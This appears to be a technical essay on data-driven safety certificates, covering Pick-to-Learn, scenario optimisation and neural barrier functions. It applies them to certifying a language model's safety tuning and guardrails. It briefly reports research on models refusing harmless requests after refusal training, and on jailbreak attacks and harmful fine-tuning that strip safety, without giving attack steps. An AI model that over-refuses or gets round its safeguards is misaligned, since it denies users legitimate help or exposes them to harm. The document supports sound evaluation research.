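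Paccagnan and colleagues compared P2L with an ordinary held-out test and with *conformal prediction*, which scores a set of withheld points and sets the region's boundary at the score that gives the required guarantee. For both alternatives, they tried nine ways of splitting the data, from 10% to 90%, and kept the smallest region with a suitable certificate. They matched the conformal certificate to P2L's and required the held-out bound to be no higher than P2L's. They did not correct δ for the choice among nine splits, and this omission favoured the alternatives.

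Over 20,000 repetitions, the median region had an area of 0.362 with P2L, 0.406 with the held-out test and 0.410 with conformal prediction, which makes P2L's 11 to 12% smaller. In each repetition, Paccagnan and colleagues also generated 500,000 new end states and measured how many landed outside the region. This share was also lowest with P2L.

The comparison is fair, and P2L did better. The problem probably suits P2L, though. The outermost points determine the region, and P2L picks those points, so a few dozen are enough. When the classes overlap or the labels are noisy, there may be many more failures to pick or count. The data also came from a simulator, so an engineer who wanted a smaller region could have generated more points. P2L's advantage would matter more if each point came from a physical experiment.

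### The cost of repeated training

In the small digit problem, P2L took 24 times as long as the held-out approach. For the company, retraining would take little computation, because the training sets have between 1 and 50 requests, and one pass over each of them involves 1,275 examples in total. Most of the computation would go into checking the unpicked requests after every round. 50 picks require 51 checks of almost 10,000 requests each, or about 510,000 runs of the model. If a training step takes three times as much computation as a run, ordinary fine-tuning with three passes over the data is equivalent to about 90,000 runs. Adding ten requests at a time reduces the number of checks to six, and the total to about 60,000 runs.

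In practice, P2L needs an automatic oracle. A program can instantly check whether the model chose "answer" or "refuse". But if the safety property depends on a human moderator reading what the model wrote, the moderator would have to read hundreds of thousands of newly written answers during the loop, compared with 1,000 for the held-out test.

### Which one to use

The choice depends mainly on how much the withheld examples would have improved the model. The company can estimate this by training on 8,000 requests and then on 9,000. If the results are almost the same, another 1,000 would probably add little, and the company should hold them out. The results are likely to be this close if the company can collect thousands of labelled requests and starts from a capable pretrained model. P2L is easier to justify when there are only a few hundred examples, each one is expensive, and a small number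 of them determine the result.

The company may still want P2L because it gives reviewers a short list of decisive requests to read, which a held-out test doesn't provide. It can have both by running P2L on 9,000 requests and testing the final model on the other 1,000. If it splits δ equally between the two certificates, it can use whichever bound is lower. A test with no errors would then give a bound of 0.53%.

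## Learned constraints and safe controllers

For about twenty years, control engineers have used the *scenario approach* to obtain guarantees from a few decisive examples. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2004) gave an early account of it. An engineer needs a design, such as the settings of a controller, that satisfies a known constraint under uncertain conditions. The engineer records N cases of those conditions and picks the best design that satisfies the constraint in all of them. A case can be a single measurement or, as in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), a whole sequence of disturbances over the controller's planning period. The risk is the probability that the chosen design breaks the constraint in a new case.

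### A speed limit from braking tests

Suppose the operator of a driverless shuttle wants the highest speed limit at which the shuttle can still stop within 20 metres. The operator has records of 1,000 emergency stops from 36 km/h, made under randomly sampled conditions. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so the operator can calculate a highest safe speed from each record. The longest stop took 12.8 metres. From 45 km/h it would have taken 12.8 × (45/36)² = 20 metres, so the operator sets the limit at 45 km/h.

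The longest recorded stop alone determines the limit, so deleting any of the other 999 records would not change it. A new stop can break the constraint only if it is longer than all the recorded ones.

Consider the longest possible stops, which together have probability ε. The speed limit's risk can exceed ε only if none of the N recorded stops is among them, and the probability of that is (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to δ = 0.01 with N = 1,000 gives an upper bound of 0.46% on the risk. A held-out test of 1,000 cases with no failures would give the same bound, but here the operator used all 1,000 records to choose the limit and held none out.

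### A bound before the data arrive

The speed limit is a single number determined by one record, but many designs involve several numbers. A problem is *convex*, roughly, if the permitted designs form a region without dents and the quantity being minimised has no separate valleys. In a convex problem, a design with d adjustable numbers has at most d *support constraints*, which are the constraints whose removal would change the solution. With two numbers, for example, the best design typically lies at a corner where two boundaries of the permitted region meet, and removing the other boundaries would not move it.

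Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, turned this limit into a bound that an engineer can state before collecting any data. The probability that the risk exceeds ε is at most

Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i).

This is the held-out formula for d − 1 failures in N cases. A convex design with 11 adjustable numbers and 1,000 recorded cases therefore gets a bound of 2.0% at δ = 0.01, the same as a held-out test with ten failures in 1,000 cases.

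The proof begins with a problem that always has exactly d support constraints, and with only d recorded cases. Campi and Garatti show that the risk of the resulting design is then at most α with probability α^d, whatever the problem and the distribution. For a speed limit based on a single stop, every risk between 0 and 100% is therefore equally likely. With N cases, each group of d is equally likely to be the decisive one, and adding up the groups gives the formula. The formula is exact for problems of this kind and an upper limit for all other convex ones.

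The result replaced an older bound, C(N, d) · (1 − ε)^(N−d), the expression Littlestone and Warmuth had found for compression schemes. The new bound can be much tighter. Campi and Garatti draw the narrowest straight strip, measured vertically, that contains 1,650 random points on a plane. Three numbers describe the strip: its slope, height and width. The new formula shows that the strip leaves out at most 1% of the distribution, with a δ of about one in 100,000. For the same 1%, the old formula gives a δ of 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

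An engineer can also use the formula to plan how many cases to collect. For ten adjustable numbers, a risk of at most 1% and a δ of one in 100,000, it requires 2,942 cases, compared with 8,675 under the older bound. The limit on support constraints also holds when a convex design has to meet several criteria, each with its own dataset. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) uses this limit to calculate how much data to collect for each criterion.

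Convexity matters only because it limits the number of support constraints. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), a paper on scheduling power plants, points out that the rest of the proof works without convexity. If someone can show in another way that a non-convex problem has at most h support constraints, and that these constraints are enough to determine the solution, the formula holds with h in place of d.

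### Counting the constraints that mattered

A design with many adjustable numbers often has far fewer support constraints than the theory allows. Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, find the smallest sphere that contains 1,000 random points in a space of 100 dimensions. This requires 101 numbers, 100 for the centre and one for the radius. With δ at one in a million, the earlier formula allows up to 15.17% of new points to fall outside the sphere.

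Only 28 points touched the sphere and determined it. Campi and Garatti show that 28 cannot replace 101 in the earlier formula, because finding 28 support constraints after the fact is weaker evidence than knowing beforehand that there could never be more. Their new formula bounds the share outside the sphere at 6.71%, compared with 5.97% if the limit of 28 had been known beforehand. The actual share was 3.67%. In 500 repetitions, the number of support constraints ranged from 20 to 43, and the actual share never exceeded the bound.

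In its current form, set out by Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, the formula is the one for stable selections. Removing a constraint that does not affect the solution leaves the solution and its support constraints unchanged, so the two theories meet here. For 1,000 cases and δ = 0.01, waiting to count has the following price:

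| Decisive cases | Bound if this limit is known beforehand | Bound if counted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46% | 0.90% |
| 2 | 0.66% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The relative penalty is highest for very simple designs. The shuttle operator knows that a single record will decide the speed limit, so they should use the first column.

The second column becomes useful if the operator later asks a question it did not design for, such as how often the shuttle would need more than 18 metres to stop from 45 km/h. Carè and colleagues prove that recorded cases that fail the new test count towards k, just as remaining failures do in P2L+. If six recorded stops would have taken more than 18 metres, including the one that set the limit, the bound is 1.8%. The bound is much higher when many cases fail the new test. Carè and colleagues give an example about placing the poles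 of a controlled system, which govern how quickly disturbances die out. In it, 8 of 2,000 cases were decisive and the bound was 1.64%. A stricter requirement, checked afterwards, raised the count to 199 and the bound to 13.91%.

For a convex problem, an engineer can find the support constraints by removing each constraint that touches the solution, one at a time, and solving again. Software such as *Scen-Opt* (2026) supports such problems, including those where the design may break some constraints for a penalty. In a non-convex problem, a constraint can affect the solution without touching it. Finding the smallest decisive set may then require trying every subset of the data, and *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) notes that the time this takes typically grows exponentially with N. However, any valid decisive set gives a true certificate, even if it is not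 the smallest, and a training algorithm can record one as it runs.

### A neural network that argues for safety

*Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) uses this idea to train a network whose output serves as an argument that a moving system is safe. The network computes a number V for each state of the system, such as each combination of position and velocity. Rickard and colleagues call V a certificate, but calling its safety version a *barrier function* avoids confusion with a bound on the risk.

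V must be zero or less wherever the system can start, be positive throughout the unsafe region, and rise slowly enough along a trajectory. Suppose V is at most −2 in the starting region and at least 3 in the unsafe region, and the system runs for 100 steps. If V rises by less than 5/100 = 0.05 at every step, it stays below 3 throughout, so the system cannot enter the unsafe region. A similar function can show that the system reaches a goal, by falling at every step until it reaches a level found only inside the goal.

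An engineer with exact equations of motion could try to prove these conditions for every trajectory. Rickard and colleagues assume they have only recorded trajectories. They check the conditions on the starting and unsafe regions at a dense set of points, which needs no recordings. They then train the network to satisfy the step condition on 1,000 trajectories.

The training algorithm builds the decisive set as it runs. At each step it looks for trajectories on which the network does at least as badly as on the worst one retained so far. If the parameter change from one of them conflicts with the change from the worst retained trajectory, the algorithm learns from the new trajectory and retains it. Otherwise it continues to learn from the retained one. If the network still violates a condition at the end, the algorithm removes the retained trajectories from the data, though they still count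 as decisive, and trains again on the rest.

The proof that the retained trajectories suffice to rebuild the network seems to have a gap. Training stops when the worst loss over all the trajectories levels off, so trajectories outside the retained set can affect when it stops. Fixing the number of training steps in advance would remove this influence.

Rickard and colleagues tested the method on a simple system with two state variables, using a δ of one in 100,000 and averaging over five runs. They do not state the sizes of the decisive sets, but inverting their formula gives approximate values:

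| Property | Decisive trajectories of 1,000 | Bound from V | Observed failures | Bound from a direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 4–5 | 2.6% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Avoid the unsafe region | 14–15 | 4.4% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Do both | 9 | 3.5% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Avoid a larger unsafe region | 305 | 38.7% | 1.3% | 3.8% |

In the last row, some trajectories entered the unsafe region. The algorithm had to discard so many trajectories that the bound was about 30 times the observed failure rate.

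The direct test in the last column counts how many of the 1,000 trajectories break the rule. It gives a lower bound in every row and took seconds, whereas training V took between two and nine hours. The direct test can use every trajectory because the system was fixed before anyone recorded them, and only V was learned from the data. Someone who only wants to know how often this system fails therefore has no reason to train V. However, V does show which states are separated from danger and by how much, and Rickard and colleagues hope to use it to design controllers, where the system would no longer be fixed in advance.

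V compares better with methods that try to prove safety for every trajectory. On a model of an electric motor, an earlier method by Nejati and colleagues needed 257,149 samples to establish, with 99% confidence, that the motor was always safe. Rickard and colleagues needed 1,000 trajectories to show with the same confidence that the risk was at most 1%. This is a weaker claim, but it doesn't require knowing how sharply the system's behaviour can change from one state to the next. For a system with four state variables, the older method gave no useful guarantee even with 10^19 samples, while 1,000 trajectories gave a risk bound of 2.0%, which corresponds to two decisive trajectories.

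### Training the controller itself

Data used to design a controller cannot also serve as a direct test of it. Paccagnan and colleagues used Pick-to-Learn for this case, wrapping its training loop around existing controller design methods.

In the safety experiment, a simulated drone has 64 time steps to reach a goal region in gusty wind without entering forbidden zones. The established approach, *abstraction*, divides the possible positions and velocities into cells and uses the recorded gusts to estimate how likely each control action is to move the drone from one cell to another. It puts an interval around each estimate, wide enough to contain the true probability with high confidence, and then plans for the worst case within all the intervals. The guarantee is based on that worst case, so it becomes more conservative as the margins in the intervals accumulate.

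P2L used the same planner with much narrower intervals. The intervals no longer had to be reliable, because P2L's guarantee comes from the number of gust sequences it picks. Given 50 recorded sequences and a δ of 0.008, P2L certified a success rate above 64% on average, compared with 38% for abstraction. One sequence was used for the starting controller, and the certificate corresponds to about 7 picked sequences among the other 49. P2L's controllers also completed the mission more often in fresh simulations, especially when there were few recordings.

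P2L's certificate also holds when gusts at successive time steps are dependent, provided the 50 sequences are independent of one another. The planner treats successive gusts as independent, and abstraction relies on this for its guarantee, but real gusts last longer than one step.

Still, a certificate that allows the drone to fail on 36% of flights is a poor basis for flying it. Paccagnan and colleagues did not include a held-out test in this comparison, and one might have given as good a bound. If a controller trained on 25 of the sequences had failed on three of the other 25, the held-out bound would also have been about 36%.

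P2L was compared with PAC-Bayes on a simpler problem, which was to tune two settings of a controller from 128 recordings so that its operating cost would stay below a limit. P2L gave an average risk bound of 29.4%, and the actual risk was 16.4%. For PAC-Bayes, the bound was 35.3% and the actual risk was 17.9%.

In the robust-control experiment, the machine's physical parameters were uncertain. Paccagnan and colleagues took two standard test systems, one of them a helicopter, and generated 10,000 versions of each by randomly changing these parameters. One controller had to work for every version of a system and limit the effect of random disturbances, which engineers measure with the H₂ norm.

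The classical method makes this problem convex by requiring a single mathematical proof of stability that covers all 10,000 versions, which is a stricter requirement than stability itself. As Paccagnan and colleagues widened the range of the parameters, the classical method performed worse and worse, and eventually found no controller that met this requirement. P2L solved the harder, non-convex problem, with a separate stability proof for each version it had picked and none for the rest. Its controllers kept the H₂ norm well below 1 throughout.

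The guarantee in this experiment limits the probability that a new version of the machine will have a higher H₂ norm than the worst of the picked versions. An engineer who needs the norm to stay below a particular value must check that the worst picked version is below it. Paccagnan and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 datasets and found the bounds informative, but they do not state how many versions P2L retained.

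### Rules inferred from permitted behaviour

In all these experiments, someone had written the constraint down. The shuttle had to stop within 20 metres, and the drone had to stay out of marked zones. Sometimes the rule is unwritten, and the designer has only recordings of people who follow it. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry proposed a way to infer such rules.

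Their method assumes that we know what the people are trying to achieve, such as a short route through a warehouse, and that they choose at random among the permitted routes, with better routes exponentially more likely. We can then calculate how often people would use each aisle if nothing were forbidden. Suppose half of all routes would pass through one aisle, but none of 20 recorded routes does. Without a rule against using that aisle, the chance of this is about one in a million. Forbidding the aisle doubles the predicted probability of every recorded route, so the 20 together become about a million times more likely.

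If only 1% of routes would use an aisle, and none of the 20 recorded routes does, forbidding that aisle makes the recordings only 1.2 times more likely. The method therefore adds prohibitions one at a time. It starts with the one that rules out the largest share of the predicted routes without ruling out any recorded one, and it stops when the improvement becomes too small.

This procedure is also a stable compression. A recorded route affects the result only by showing that people use an aisle the method would otherwise have forbidden. Keeping one route through each such aisle is enough, chosen by an order fixed in advance. Deleting the other routes changes nothing, because the improvement from a prohibition depends only on the share of predicted routes it rules out. A new route that breaks an inferred rule would have prevented that rule, and so would have changed the selection. The bound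 for stable selections therefore applies, and it is 12% for 200 recorded routes, 10 of them decisive, and δ = 0.01.

But this 12% only limits how overly strict the inferred rules can be, because at most 12% of new routes by the same people would break them. It does not limit how often the rules would permit something that is really forbidden. A method that never forbade anything would have zero risk by this measure, since no route could break its rules.

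More recordings of permitted behaviour do not solve this problem. Suppose people avoid a corner of the warehouse in the same way whether it is forbidden or just off their route. The recordings then have the same distribution in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can show which is true. Scobee and Sastry can draw a conclusion only because they assume a model of how people choose, and the compression bound does not test that model.

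An assumption about the shape of the rule can help. If we know that the permitted positions form an upright rectangle, the smallest rectangle around the recorded positions can err only by being too cautious, and the certificate limits how often it does. A pillar in the middle of the floor makes the assumption false. People walk around the pillar on all sides, so the smallest rectangle around their positions includes it. There are still at most four decisive positions, so the certificate looks just as good.

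The gap is more serious when a robot plans its own routes. The certificate applies to new routes chosen by the people in the recordings, but a robot looking for the shortest permitted route may go straight through an area that those people avoided and the method failed to forbid.

The designer can bound the rate of wrongly permitted behaviour only with examples of forbidden behaviour, or with an oracle that can recognise it when the finished robot is tested. If the learned rule rejects all of 200 held-out violations, it misses at most 2.3% of violations from the same source, with 99% confidence. The company with the language model is better placed than the designer because its reviewers marked some requests "refuse" and others "answer", so it can use its data to detect both kinds of mistake.

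## Setting up safety fine-tuning of a language model as a compression scheme

The company could use its 10,000 labelled requests to certify its assistant by fine-tuning it inside the Pick-to-Learn (P2L) loop. The construction below is a proposal, since Bazinet and colleagues ran P2L on DistilBERT only to classify product reviews. An assistant writes free text, and its safety depends on what it writes.

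### The construction

The company first freezes everything that training will not change: the pretrained model's weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), the temperature and the maximum answer length. It then draws N = 10,000 requests at random from its traffic, at most one per user, and reviewers label them.

Because the model chooses its words partly at random, the same request can get a harmless answer today and a harmful one tomorrow. The company handles this by attaching a random seed to each request. A case is then a triple

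z = (x, y, u),

where x is the request, y the label and u the seed. The seed fixes all the random choices in the answer, so a given model always gives the same answer to a given case. New requests come with new seeds, and the risk averages over both. If the model answers one request harmfully a tenth of the time, that request contributes a tenth of its probability to the risk. A company worried about users who press "regenerate" could attach ten seeds to each case and count the case as a failure if any of the ten answers is harmful.

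The oracle must be automatic and stay the same throughout. A program can check for refusals, but judging the content of an answer requires a frozen classifier, so one that an outside provider updates partway through is unsuitable.

The training routine takes an ordered list of cases and returns an adapter. The company fixes the learning rate, the number of steps, the initial values and the routine's random seed, so that the same list always gives the same adapter. Each case needs a text for the model to imitate, which can be a standard refusal if the request is marked "refuse" and an answer from another frozen model if it is marked "answer". Both texts depend only on the case. The routine may also mix in thousands of general examples to keep the model useful. If the company chose these independently of the 10,000 cases, they are part of the rebuilding rule and do not increase the bound.

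P2L then runs this routine in a loop, starting from the frozen model. To find the worst failure, the company needs a finer score than the oracle's pass-or-fail verdict, such as the classifier's estimated probability that the answer breaks the rule. It also needs a fixed way to break ties. A poor score may make the loop pick more cases than necessary, but the certificate remains valid.

Suppose the loop picks 50 cases and the model handles all the others correctly. The company could then state:

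> With 99% confidence, this model, with this system prompt and temperature, fails the oracle's test on at most 0.79% of new requests from this source.

The 50 is an assumption, and only an experiment could show how many cases the loop would really pick.

### Where ordinary practice breaks the guarantee

If the pretrained model has already seen some of the 10,000 requests with their correct responses, it may pass them from memory. P2L then picks fewer cases, and the bound comes out too low. In the extreme case, a model that has memorised all 10,000 gives k = 0 and a bound of 0.065%, whatever its real risk. Drawing the requests after freezing the model prevents this. Some may still repeat well-known texts from the pretraining data, but this is harmless because future requests will repeat those texts equally often. Lamb and colleagues explain that the frozen model has to be independent of the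 sample but may contain a lot of information about the distribution.

**Hand-picked and cleaned prompts.** Safety teams often train on prompts that specialists wrote to provoke bad behaviour. These are not a random sample of the company's traffic, so a certificate based on them would not apply to that traffic. The company can instead use them to improve the starting model without weakening the bound. Filtering requests one at a time, as Lamb and colleagues do when they drop prompts longer than 5,000 characters, keeps the remaining requests independent, but the certificate then covers only requests that pass the filter. Removing near-duplicates breaks independence, because whether one request stays depends on the others.

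Engineers usually save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best results. If they compare the checkpoints on all 10,000 cases in every round of P2L, the unpicked cases influence training and the selection is no longer stable. Treating the choices as a message would repair the proof but loosen the bound. With ten checkpoints in each of 50 rounds, and the number of rounds fixed in advance, there are 10^50 possible sequences of choices, and covering them all raises the bound from 0.79% to 2.5%. It is better to fix the number of training steps beforehand or compare checkpoints on separate data.

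If someone rewrites the system prompt after reading the failures, the prompt also depends on the certification data. Lamb and colleagues note that such a prompt needs its own code, whose length counts towards the bound. Six freely chosen tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 take about 100 bits, which would raise the bound to 1.9%. A code based on a frozen language model would encode ordinary sentences in fewer bits. For the same reason, once the team has studied how its model failed on these 10,000 requests, it needs new ones to certify the next release.

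In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can fit the construction even though the model generates much of its own training data, because the construction only requires that the picked cases determine the result. They do if the prompts come from the picked cases or from an independent collection, and the seeds and the reward model are fixed. A thousand answers generated for one picked request still count as one decisive example.

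The guarantee fails if the training prompts include unpicked requests, or if the reward model learned from ratings of answers to such requests. If human raters score new answers during training, the company would have to replace them with a frozen reward model, because nobody can rerun their judgements. Recorded conversations are also a problem, because a user's second message responds to what the old model said. Certifying only the first request in each conversation avoids this.

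Two training runs on the same 50 cases may produce different adapters, because the result of adding many rounded numbers depends slightly on their order, and parallel chips can change that order between runs. Bazinet and colleagues require a deterministic rebuilding rule, but the statistical guarantee can still hold despite this noise. P2L trains on each list only once, so if the noise is independent of the data, we can treat it as if it had been drawn beforehand for every possible list. The theorem then applies to whatever noise occurred. The company must not repeat a round because it dislikes the result, and it should test the cases separately so that other requests in a batch cannot influence an answer.

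The noise would still prevent an outside reviewer from rebuilding exactly the same model. To make an exact rebuild possible, the company must either use software that performs the calculations in a fixed order or record the noise in a message, which could be very long.

**Changes after certification.** Companies often store a finished model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, and the certificate does not automatically apply to this smaller version. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet et al.) bounds how often such versions of DistilBERT and GPT-2 give different answers from the originals. The bound was about 2% for the best four-bit versions. Adding 2% to 0.79% would make the certificate too weak to be useful, so the company should reduce the precision inside the training routine, before P2L tests the model.

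### Can public benchmarks count as unseen?

A company can freeze its model before collecting requests. Researchers who certify existing models on public benchmarks usually can't, because the benchmarks are often older than the models. Lamb and colleagues use two guardrail families in their main experiments, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. The BeaverTails benchmark appeared in 2023, a year before Llama Guard 3 and two years before Qwen3Guard. Lamb and colleagues write only that they are "not aware" of the benchmarks being in the models' training data.

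That is weak assurance, particularly for BeaverTails. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists it among three widely used datasets for safety training, so a guardrail developer had good reason to train on it. Low error on the benchmark's test examples would not settle the question either, because those examples have been public for just as long.

Even a developer who never trained on a benchmark may have used it to choose between versions of a model. Lamb and colleagues describe their four benchmarks as standard evaluation sets for these guardrails. They took their certification data for Egida, a collection of responses to attempted misuse, from its test split. If a developer kept the best of 100 versions, correcting for the choice would add only ln 100, or 4.6, to the complexity term, but outsiders rarely know how many versions there were. Direct training on the examples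 could bias the result much more, and no formula corrects for an unknown amount of such training.

Certificates on public benchmarks therefore depend on an assumption that their authors cannot check. They are useful for comparing methods, but a company that wants to rely on a certificate should collect new data.

### Three places to put the learning

So far the company has trained an adapter on the assistant. It could instead leave the assistant unchanged and learn a rule that is applied to its internal activity, or train a separate guardrail. P2L can certify any of these, but the amount of work and the meaning of the certificate depend on which one the company chooses.

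| | Adapter on the assistant | Rule on frozen activations | Separate guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in each round | Write and judge new answers to all unpicked requests | Apply the rule to stored numbers | Run the guardrail on stored conversations |
| Source of verdicts | Program or frozen classifier | Reviewers' labels | Reviewers' labels |
| What the certificate covers | The assistant's answers | The rule's verdicts | The guardrail's verdicts on one assistant |

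The adapter design gives the most direct guarantee, because the guarantee applies to what users receive. It is also the most expensive design, since 50 picks require writing and judging about half a million answers. The adapter's size does not affect the bound, so the company could use an ordinary adapter with millions of parameters.

**A rule on frozen activations.** Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute as it processes a text. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn a region of safe activations with flat sides, called a polytope. They take the activations at the last word of a text and pass them through a small trained network, the concept encoder, to get a list of features f. The text counts as safe if

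φ_j · f ≤ ξ_j for every j from 1 to K,

where each φ_j is a learned direction and ξ_j a learned limit. If a text under construction leaves the region, their method changes the activations just enough to bring them back before the model chooses the next word.

Chen and colleagues tested this on nine methods of tricking a model into harmful answers. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B, while scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. They do not provide a certificate. They write that a more rigorous theory is missing and that existing bounds for learning polytopes rely on assumptions that are hard to verify.

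The polytope's training method is not a sample compression scheme, although it resembles a support vector machine. Examples well inside or well outside the polytope do not contribute to the main part of the loss. But they can still affect the result, because they are used in earlier training steps and in another part of the loss that keeps the encoder's features sparse.

The company could apply P2L to this method or use a support vector machine, whose selection is already stable. Either way, it only has to run the language model once on each request and store the activations. With 4,096 activations per request, as in Llama2-7B, 10,000 requests take about 80 megabytes, and P2L can test the rule on all the requests almost instantly.

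The number of decisive examples could still be large. Determining a flat surface in 4,096 dimensions may take 4,097 examples, which would put the bound above 40% for 10,000 requests. Errors on the training data also count toward the total. The polytope for Llama2-7B had a test accuracy of 91%. A rule with the same error rate on its training data would make about 900 errors, so the bound would be about 10% even with no other decisive examples.

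Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) later got better results in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, where they trained a separate polytope for each category of harm in BeaverTails. On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, the polytopes reached accuracies of 95 to 99%, usually with only two flat sides. At those error rates, failures alone would add 100 to 500 to k, giving bounds between 1.4% and 5.9%.

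Even with two flat sides, the polytope may depend on a great many examples, because each side is a surface in a space of 16,384 features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each activation with a few active features. Uehara and colleagues trained it on all the activations in their dataset, so deleting any text could change the features and therefore the polytope. The company could avoid this by training the autoencoder on other texts, which need no labels.

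A more basic limitation is that this certificate covers only verdicts, not the answers the assistant writes after its activations have changed. When Chen and colleagues compared their polytope with an ordinary small network on Llama2-7B, the network classified 97% of test examples correctly and the polytope 91%, but the polytope was the better defence. The design with the better accuracy certificate could therefore be the worse defence. To certify the defence, the company would have to judge the written answers, and it would lose much of the saving in computation.

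Training a separate guardrail leaves the assistant unchanged, so the company can record the assistant's answers once and have people label them once. P2L then runs the guardrail on the same stored texts in every round. This makes human judgement practical, which it isn't for the adapter.

The data must come from the assistant that the guardrail will monitor. Lamb and colleagues define the risk for a fixed generator, including its weights, system prompt, decoding settings and incoming prompts, and a change to any of these requires a new certificate. The bound on the guardrail's error rate also limits how often a harmful answer reaches a user, because that happens only when the assistant writes one and the guardrail misses it.

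The guardrail seems the best choice for a first experiment because each round requires few resources, people can supply the verdicts, and the certificate concerns a decision the system actually makes.

### The nearest existing certificates

Lamb and colleagues certify separate guardrails. Their PAC-Bayes bounds penalize the length of the adapter's code, so they don't identify decisive examples. They tested five guardrails with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, at 95% confidence. The ordinary adapters use the standard method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA-GT is the very small adapter, which takes as few as 80 bits. The ranges below cover the five guardrails.

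| Benchmark | Training examples | LoRA: bound | LoRA: test error | LoRA-GT: bound | LoRA-GT: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 100% | 8.7–11.2% | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 100% | 8.0–11.6% | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 100% | 10.6–11.8% | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 100% | 14.0–14.6% | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |

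On BeaverTails, the bounds for LoRA-GT are close to the test errors, so a better theorem could tighten them only slightly. The problem is that the guardrail misjudges one answer in six, which makes it a weak safeguard. The ordinary adapters make fewer errors on every benchmark, although their bounds are vacuous.

The bounds did not depend much on the size of the guardrail. On BeaverTails, the bound was 16.9% for the version of Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters and 17.4% for the version with 0.6 billion. The length of the adapter's code relative to the amount of data mattered more. Storing each trained number in two bits gave the lowest bounds on average for the two small benchmarks, but four bits were better for the two large ones, because there the extra rounding errors at two bits outweighed the benefit of a shorter code.

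Each certificate applies only to texts from the same source as its benchmark. The answers in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, and those in Aegis from a version of Mistral-7B. OpenAI Moderation contains prompts but no answers. If a company labelled new conversations from its own assistant, it could recompute the bound for a finished guardrail without retraining it. But those conversations would also be a held-out test set, so the company could use the simpler bound instead.

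Lamb and colleagues compared their PAC-Bayes certificates for LoRA-GT with bounds computed from held-out data. When they held out very little data, the PAC-Bayes bounds were much lower, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out bounds matched them once about 10% of the training data was held out on the two small benchmarks and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other.

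A held-out test can also certify the more accurate ordinary adapters. With LoRA, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard failed on 9.7% of 196 test examples from Egida and 14.1% of 33,396 from BeaverTails. These examples give upper bounds on the failure rate of about 16% and 14.6%, after correcting for the choice among six adapter settings. The PAC-Bayes bounds for the same guardrail with LoRA-GT were 36.0% and 16.9%. For these datasets, a company would have done better to train an ordinary adapter and test it on held-out examples.

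These results also set a target for P2L, which could use the ordinary adapter without its size loosening the bound. On Egida, P2L could pick about 180 of the 792 examples and still match the 36.0% if the adapter failed on 9.7% of the rest. On BeaverTails, it could pick about 8,900 of the 300,567 and still match the 16.9% if the adapter failed on 14.1% of the rest. An adapter trained on so few examples might well fail more often than that, but the experiment would be easy to run on Egida.

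### How few examples safety tuning has needed

A useful certificate depends on whether a few examples can teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Federico Bianchi and colleagues found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) that mixing a few hundred safety examples into ordinary fine-tuning data made their models much safer, but adding more led the models to refuse harmless requests as well. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports the same trade-off and recommends a small subset of examples that covers different behaviours and categories of harm.

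*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the number of safety examples and the kind of response in them. With 256 examples that contained only a statement of refusal, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2 to 3% of harmful requests, but it also answered fewer than half of the harmless requests in two sets designed to look harmful. With 2,048 such examples, it answered fewer than a fifth. With 256 examples that gave only the reasons for refusing, the model answered 60 to 71% of the harmless requests and complied with 2 to 6% of the harmful ones. Adding more of these examples made little difference to how often it answered.

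Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found that an even smaller set of ten examples was enough to make a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model refuse harmful requests effectively. They suggest that safety training mainly activates the model's existing knowledge of what makes a request harmful.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues got down to one. They first damaged the safety of several models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful question–answer pairs, and then trained them on a single refusal for ten passes. The table shows how many of 330 harmful requests the models complied with:

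| Model | Before the damage | After the damage | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by analysing how training on refusals changes the model's parameters. These changes lie mostly along a few directions, which are nearly opposite to the changes from harmful training, so one example can indicate how to reverse the harmful changes. For GPT-4.1 they used ten examples, the minimum that the provider's fine-tuning service accepts.

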